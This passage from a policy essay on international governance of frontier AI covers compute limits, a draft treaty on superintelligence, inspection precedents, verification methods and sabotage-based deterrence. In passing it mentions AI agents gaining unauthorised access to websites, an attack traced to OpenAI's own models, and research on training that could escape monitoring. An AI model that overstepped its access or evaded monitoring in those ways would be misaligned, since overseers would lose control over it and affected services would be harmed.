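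A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would still catch the largest runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says have grown about fivefold a year. It would miss smaller runs that reached the same ability with better algorithms. To catch such runs, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller sites. According to *The Closing Window*, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

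### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues, who work on the institute's governance team, wrote their draft agreement in November 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would be led by the United States and China, and has three bands for new training runs:

- Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission.
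- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval, in advance, from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show them the code and data and use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned, with exceptions for activities that the agreement's technical body considers safe, such as some medical technology.

The ban begins at one-hundredth of the compute in the example above, slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, so the agreement would not take away AI that a country already had. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models.

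To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Each government would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to installation in a declared facility.

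Sixteen H100s, the cutoff for registration, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. The cutoff therefore works well with 2025 algorithms. If better algorithms then reduced the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the cutoff would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same assurance.

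This is why the draft also limits research, which is its most unusual demand. It would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training that could escape monitoring, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to permit under supervision. Each government would need an agency to track researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

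Scher and colleagues argue that inspecting AI research is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI without attracting attention. Research inspectors would need to know what people are thinking about and writing to each other, which goes further than looking inside a building for chips. Governments would be limiting scientific inquiry and speech, which they might find harder to justify at home than inspecting data centres.

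Another weakness of the draft is that it pays much more attention to training new models than to how people use existing ones. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research substantially, and that monitoring would become harder if this changed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI was speeding up its own research. If existing models can help invent better algorithms, inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which would reveal far more about a country's companies and government.

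### Who would control the inspectors

The first members of the agreement's Executive Council would be the United States and China. The Council's proactive decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the agreement and propose amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. A country such as Brazil or France could therefore be bound by an amendment it had opposed.

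A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to "Protective Actions", as would states that had never joined. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

Under these provisions, the draft's institution would rest on consent only for the United States and China, since neither could be outvoted. It would come close to having binding authority over other states, without giving them a vote on the body that exercises it. The draft also could not by itself make force against a state outside the agreement lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe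 training a model as one.

### What states accept for chemical and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already give inspectors rights of entry. Under the convention, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. That state cannot veto the inspection, but the convention's Executive Council can stop it by a three-quarters vote.

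The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's ordinary nuclear inspection agreement. The IAEA developed it after Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who checked only declared material. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment, and lets inspectors look for undeclared activities. More than 140 states had a protocol in force by 2025.

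| Arrangement | Who can start an inspection | Who can stop it | How soon inspectors get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | Within about five days of notice |
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA | No vote, but the state may propose another way to answer the IAEA's question | After 24 hours' notice, or two hours during a visit to the same site |
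| The institute's draft | Any member may ask, or the Council may propose one | The United States or China | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |

The draft would place weaker challenge inspection requirements on the United States and China than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Each could block an inspection of its own territory by refusing to agree to it in the Council. The draft partly compensates by relying on whistleblowers, whom members must protect and offer asylum, and on the two countries' own intelligence services. It also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

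The draft's routine inspections would demand much more. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites continuously, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But the draft would also require a Chinese official's signature before every medium-sized training run in Ohio, and an American official's before every such run in Shanghai. A chemical company in Ohio needs no Chinese signature to start a new process. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. However, those inspectors work for the American government, so they do not affect its sovereignty.

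The nearest precedent between the superpowers is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it let each side keep inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. They did not need to go inside, because a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it. But a model can leave a data centre over a cable, and the chips look the same whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Measuring heat and electricity from the gate would provide clues, but probably not enough to satisfy a rival.

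Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. The claim about great powers is true of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and the American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. The claim is less true of chemical weapons, since Russia and the United States both let international inspectors verify the destruction of their declared stocks. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. No member requested such an inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a great power would respond to one.

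### Checks that reveal less

Inspection intrudes on a state's sovereignty partly because of what inspectors might learn. A company's model may be worth billions of dollars, and a government may use the same chips for military work. Several methods could confirm that a developer followed a rule without showing inspectors the model.

The simplest way to enforce a ban on training is to restrict the hardware. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones and check them regularly without looking at the data. A hospital or ministry could keep using an existing model, but this method would not help inspectors check a permitted training run.

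For that, inspectors could repeat some of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the file but changes if anyone alters it.
2. After the run, inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust, cut off from the outside world, repeats those intervals using the declared code and data.
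4. The computer reports only whether the results match the saved copies closely enough.

A fairly small sample can be effective. If the developer lied about 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false report (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). However, the checks cover only the chips inspectors know about. A state determined to cheat could hide hardware or disguise its use, so these methods cannot replace the search for undeclared sites.

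A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to repeat the work by letting a developer prove mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing the data that went into it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that, as of early 2025, the main type of proof still required enormous amounts of extra computing and did not hide the model's architecture. *Confidential computing* is more practical. A protected part of the chip keeps the data secret and signs a statement of which program it ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this a promising method for international agreements, but both sides would have to trust the chip, and the United States and China may not trust each other's chip designs.

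If forecasts from 2025 were right, none of this was ready to replace on-site inspectors in 2026. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that chips able to withstand tampering by a competent state were probably two to five years away, so late 2027 at the earliest. They knew of little progress since an earlier study had made the same estimate. They thought fitting existing chips with new controls could take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. An agreement signed in 2026 would have to rely mainly on people, cameras, seals and cables, and governments would object to these more strongly at more sensitive sites. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, but a military data centre is also an obvious place for a secret project.

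Even good inspection technology may go unused. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on devices that could check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium, showing only a pass or fail to hide the details of the design. The governments never put the system into use.

### Does enforcement make treaties work?

Inspectors can detect a violation, but someone else has to respond to it. In the two-state game, deterring a state from racing required the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to exceed the gain from racing, so even perfect inspection would not deter a state if there were no penalty.

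In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the quantitative research on treaties' effects. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the project, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones in a *meta-analysis*. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

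Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For the other five areas, the team compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had the potential to make these treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that a treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

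Oversight and transparency made no measurable difference in the review, which is a reason for caution about plans to begin with inspection and add penalties later. The result is unlikely to have come by chance from trying many comparisons, because the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a comparison by enforcement mechanism before the review was complete.

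But the review is weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, it converted each result into a *Z-statistic*, which measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. "No measurable effect" can also mean that there were too few good studies. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the American–Soviet missile agreements, which are the closest precedents for inspections between AI powers. There is no reason to expect human rights reporting and a guard outside a missile factory to work equally well as oversight.

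The timing of treaties' effects also complicates the case for penalties. Studies found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal process that follows. They also found that treaties tended to achieve less as more countries negotiated them, possibly because each compromise weakened the text. Both findings support starting with serious talks among a few leading states, as the institute's draft does, though its penalties would then fall mostly on states that took no part in those talks.

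### Trade measures and the Security Council

The mildest penalties are economic. Members of an agreement could freeze a violator's assets or use trade bans like those in the certification scheme. They could impose these measures without the violator's permission and lift them once it complies. The draft would also deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, which would give a country without its own chip industry a strong reason to join.

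Trade measures work best against the countries that matter least. A state that imports all its chips would feel a ban within a few years, as its existing chips wore out. But the United States designs most AI chips itself, and China is learning to make its own. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle pressure Washington by withholding processors and lithography machines, but both depend on American protection. Even a poor and isolated state may decide that a weapon is worth the hardship. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

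The UN Security Council has used its binding powers against unwilling states. It sent inspectors to destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, and it imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test in 2006.

The veto, however, protects the permanent members and their friends. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its main means of reporting who was breaking them. The institute's draft would have a similar problem, because the United States and China could each block their own punishment.

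### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot rely on the Security Council may threaten to act alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a state that sees its rival close to building an AI that would give the rival permanent dominance. Waiting is too dangerous, so the state threatens to disable the project, first by covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The rival gives up because it knows the project would be disabled before completion. The paper replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while another turned its lead in AI into an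 insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will make such threats anyway, and policy can at best make them more stable.

Sabotage is attractive because no state has to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. But it violates sovereignty far more than inspection does, because the target has not consented, and an armed strike would conflict with the UN Charter's ban on force.

Knowing when to act is also much harder than it was in the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage has to come before the AI is finished, when outsiders can only guess how dangerous it will be. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained permanent dominance, and expects to lose 20 in the conflict that sabotage would start. If sabotage were sure to work, the state would do better to attack whenever it thought the chance of dominance was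 above 20%. A false alarm that raised its estimate from 10% to 25% would be enough to start a war over a harmless project, and the rival might not know it had been close to the threshold.

Better information would make such mistakes less likely, which is a reason to combine deterrence with inspection. Smaller clusters make sabotage harder, just as they make inspection harder. A government can threaten a site with 29,000 chips if it knows where the site is, but it cannot credibly threaten 1,300 possible sites without knowing which one matters.

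Force can also end the inspections that monitor a rival's programme. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, partly to stop Iran from making a weapon. Within two weeks of the American strikes, Iran had suspended its cooperation with the IAEA and the agency's inspectors had left the country. They could no longer verify where Iran's enriched uranium was.

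## Would the leading powers accept limits on their sovereignty?

Nobody can force the United States or China to admit inspectors or stop a training run, so any limit on their AI needs their consent. *Realists*, who belong to one of the main schools of thought in international relations, expect both to refuse. They reason that states must look after their own security because no higher authority can protect them. States therefore worry that a rival will gain more from an agreement, since it could later use that advantage against them. In the realists' view, a great power would be least willing to limit a technology that might decide which state is strongest.

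This objection goes further than the racing argument, in which both states may want a pause and lack only a reliable way to enforce it. A realist expects a state to reject even a perfectly enforced pause if the pause would leave it weaker relative to its rival.

### Relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is what a state gains from an agreement, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. *U* is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for its partner's gain.

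A treaty capping AI training runs can fail even if it would make both the United States and China better off, because each country may also care about gaining less than the other. Suppose a verified cap is worth 5 to China but only 3 to the United States, which has a lead to give up. If *k* is the weight each country puts on the difference between their gains, the cap's value is 3 − 2*k* to Washington and 5 + 2*k* to Beijing. China would sign however much it minded falling behind, but the United States would refuse if *k* were above 1.5.

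China might save the treaty by making a concession, such as accepting stricter inspections than the United States does. If that made the cap worth 4 to each country, the gap would disappear and *k* would no longer matter. A shared danger would also help. If the cap spared each country an expected loss of 10 from an AI disaster, its value to the United States would rise to 13 − 2*k*, and the United States would sign unless *k* was above 6.5. The realist argument is therefore weakest when a treaty preserves the balance of power or when both sides fear the same danger.

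Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state's willingness to accept limits depends on how sure it is of winning the AI race. A state that cannot tell whether it will win or lose has reason to favour rules that protect the loser. As it grows more confident, it wants fewer rules, or rules that only keep others out. Powerful states also worry that a rival will cheat or gain control of the institution.

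### The Baruch Plan

An early test came in June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, based on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's idea of international ownership. It had four main terms:

- An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and would license the rest.
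- The authority's inspectors could enter any country to look for secret work.
- Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. He refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials objected that the authority would interfere in their country's internal affairs, and expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in it. The Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent, and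 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps mattered because whoever went first took most of the risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The same rules would also have taken more sovereignty from the Soviet Union, because its security relied much more on secrecy. And after the United States disarmed, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to learn.

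All this fits the realist account, but it doesn't show that every plan would have failed. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought Baruch's provisions on punishment would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. A milder plan might have done better, although Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and had little reason to stop. Notably, the United States offered to give up its monopoly, though it would have kept its bombs until last.

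An AI pause would raise the same difficulty. The leading country would enter it with the best models and researchers who knew how they were made, and its rival would have to trust that the pause was not meant to preserve that lead.

### Has a great power ever given up a decisive weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find more broadly that no major power has clearly accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that lacked a substitute, but this finding depends on how they explain the apparent exceptions. At the time of the Biological Weapons Convention, British analysts judged that germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beside the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the superpowers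 had largely lost interest in putting them there. The treaty also limits only deployment. Other states can see deployment and match it faster than they could catch up with a secret research programme.

This argument can become circular. After a great power gives up a weapon, analysts can nearly always find another that did a similar job and conclude that the first was replaceable. That conclusion is informative only if governments considered the weapon replaceable before they signed. The British assessment of germ weapons meets that standard, but each of the other cases needs similar evidence.

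The Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible counterexample, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list it as a precedent for international verification. Russia and the United States both accepted intrusive inspections of their arsenals under the convention. Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, finishing in 2017, and the United States destroyed nearly 28,000 tonnes, finishing in 2023. But both also had nuclear weapons and modern conventional forces, so the convention shows only that great powers sometimes let inspectors in.

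A better counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and it was not yet clear that aircraft carriers could replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy nevertheless agreed to scrap ships, limit the size of new ones and stop building battleships for ten years. Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy, accepted equality with the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues could fairly answer that the treaty had no inspectors and limited the number of battleships without banning them. The navies also kept competing in cruisers, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

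The Washington Naval Treaty lasted as long as it did partly because it fixed the balance of power. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. An AI treaty could also set unequal limits, but the starting point would be more lopsided. By the UN panel's estimates, the United States has five times as much computing power in leading AI supercomputers as China. Japanese naval officers resented a ratio of five to three, and China would be unlikely to accept a permanent ratio of five to one. The United States would lose its lead under anything close to equality.

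### The United States

American officials have rejected international control of AI in similar terms two years in a row. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he told the Council that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as the technology news site MeriTalk reported. ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Kratsios also argued that a nation's own representatives should make its laws, an argument about self-government that doesn't depend on relative power.

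President Donald Trump's reasons were closer to the realist ones. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and he spoke of AI as a contest that one side wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect a confident leader to behave this way. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He added that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted regulations. He may therefore object more to foreign control than to rules in general.

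The United States cooperates on AI when cooperation strengthens its own side. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began with a declaration in December 2025, brings friendly countries together to secure the supply of chips, energy and other inputs. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies, rely more on trusted suppliers and set up working groups. The partners may lose some freedom to choose suppliers, but none of the declaration's reported terms would slow an American developer.

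Relative power does not fully explain the American refusal. The United States also led the world in AI under President Joe Biden, yet it joined China and others in the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024. If the American attitude can change with an election, some of the present refusal comes from the people in office and may not last. But neither text limited the training of frontier models, so both are weak evidence of what another president would accept.

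### China

China's public position is nearly the reverse. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, describes the two countries as taking opposite sides in September 2026 at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there against any "drift toward global governance", while China has supported a larger role for the UN. In July, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

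China has also founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that the organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai, uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). The aims Xinhua lists do not include inspecting developers or limiting what they train.

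A realist would not be surprised that China, which is in second place, favours international rules. Limits on frontier development would hurt the leader more, and an organisation based in Shanghai gives China influence over countries that the United States has neglected. Chinese complaints also go beyond safety. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

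Supporting the UN has required little of China so far. While the United States refuses any global scheme, China can endorse one without having to open a data centre to inspectors. An offer to admit foreign inspectors if the United States did the same would be much better evidence of what China would accept. China made no such offer when the new organisation was founded.

### Europe and the middle powers

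European and other middle-sized powers have gone furthest in writing down what they want developers to do. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026) describes the declaration in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on AI. On 9 November, France gathered nine governments and nine companies behind the Paris Declaration.

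The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. They also want to align how they classify and report serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, stages that the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out.

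The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed. By the UN panel's estimates, the nine governments have at most a tenth of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, so the declaration covers some American laboratories that the governments could not cover on their own. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign.

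The declaration places few limits on its signatories' sovereignty. It leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", and Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report notes that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. A company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment, and the US government could still order an American signatory to withhold information or access.

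Several of these governments are also maintaining close ties with the United States. Britain and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration six days after the Paris one, and Anews reported that the Netherlands was expected to follow. They want stronger safety rules, but they also need American chips, so they are unlikely to punish the United States for refusing to join.

### Smaller states

For most small states, the concern is how to gain any control over AI. A country with no frontier developer loses nothing from a limit on frontier training, and it is already subject to decisions made in Washington and Beijing. At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants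 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed a global fund for building capacity, and that a UN-supported training network had 27 centres in five regions. Chips and training would let more governments test the models they buy, but would not give them a say in how an American or Chinese company trains the next one.

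Small states are more numerous, but a majority achieves little in a forum that needs everyone's agreement. This happened in talks on autonomous weapons that ended two days before the summit. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the forum in Geneva decides by consensus. The meeting ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States.

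This is probably the best recent evidence for the realists, because it concerns a military use of AI and the objectors were leading military powers. The usual way around such a veto is for willing states to write their own treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the major powers stayed out of those treaties.

### What Washington and Beijing have both accepted

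Some of the texts of 2026 do have both American and Chinese support.

| Text | United States | China | What signatories give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 ministers' Carolina Principles | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | Yes | Some secrecy, once they agree what to report |
| Extended talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Nothing before 2028 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Yes | No reported limits on developers |
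| Paris Declaration | No | No | Some secrecy about tests and incidents, without sanctions |
| San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No | Perhaps some choice of suppliers |

At a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

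The US and China have much to settle before their planned AI incident channel can work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to assign technical staff and agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not have met Chan's threshold.

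The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat broader dialogue on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he announced a separate understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither country would give up much by exchanging test methods, since a government can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without handing over a model. The exchange could still be useful, because an inspection treaty would require both sides to agree on what counts as dangerous.

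The United States and China kept competing throughout. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that neither is ready to accept its present position as final.

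### The G20 and the red lines deadline

The Carolina Principles show how easily governments can agree when an agreement requires them to give up nothing. Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the American text in September 2026. Eastland reports that it favours separate rules for each sector and advises against creating new AI regulators. G20 members China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia had helped found the Shanghai organisation two months earlier. They could defend both decisions by arguing that the organisation promotes cooperation and doesn't regulate. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen supported innovation but warned of new threats from AI and called for close international coordination.

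Reports described the endorsement as unanimous, but the United States had said it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting that year, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. The endorsement still counts against the claim in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) that the White House stands almost alone. Many governments will sign its texts even though few share its confidence that AI needs no ground rules.

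The G20's leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at a summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* previewed the summit's planned agenda of deregulation, energy and innovation, which made a binding limit on AI very unlikely.

That left almost no chance of meeting the best-known deadline for one. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By late November 2026 they had no such agreement, and Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The Paris Declaration came closest in substance, but it had no enforcement mechanism and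 neither leading power had joined it.

The failure does not show that governments were indifferent. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. Fifteen months was also very little time to negotiate any binding treaty. The missed deadline is therefore weaker evidence for the realists than the weapons talks, where governments had more than a decade.

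### Consent after a crisis

Critics of realism reply that great powers have accepted limits when a crisis frightened them. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Fear also helped produce the 1987 missile treaty. Ronald Reagan was shaken by reports that Soviet officials had feared a 1983 NATO exercise was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war that year.

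The formula for relative gains shows why fear can have this effect, and how much fear might be necessary for a treaty. In the earlier example, when *k* is 5, the United States will sign only if the treaty spares it an expected loss of more than 7. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, American leaders must believe that the treaty would cut the chance of disaster by more than seven percentage points. A near miss might persuade them of that, even though a warning from scientists may not.

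Each government also has to fear its own AI, not only its rival's. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI will want to go faster, because it will see a lead as protection. The Straits Times reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi and Trump have both talked of AI's dangers, but that doesn't mean they believe their own countries' systems could cause a disaster.

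The incidents of 2026 were a small test of the reply. About two months after OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. The attack probably helped bring about the agreement, since VOA's experts had this kind of event in mind, but both governments had other reasons to seek calmer relations. The attack did not persuade the White House to accept an international regulator.

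Past crises also led to modest concessions. After 1963 both superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, where each conducted most of the tests in its history. The Soviet Union responded to its retreat from Cuba by building many more missiles. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed Hiroshima, the most frightening demonstration of a new weapon in history. People who cite crises as a route to agreement tend to choose the ones that ended in a treaty, and there are too few cases to estimate how often crises lead to treaties.

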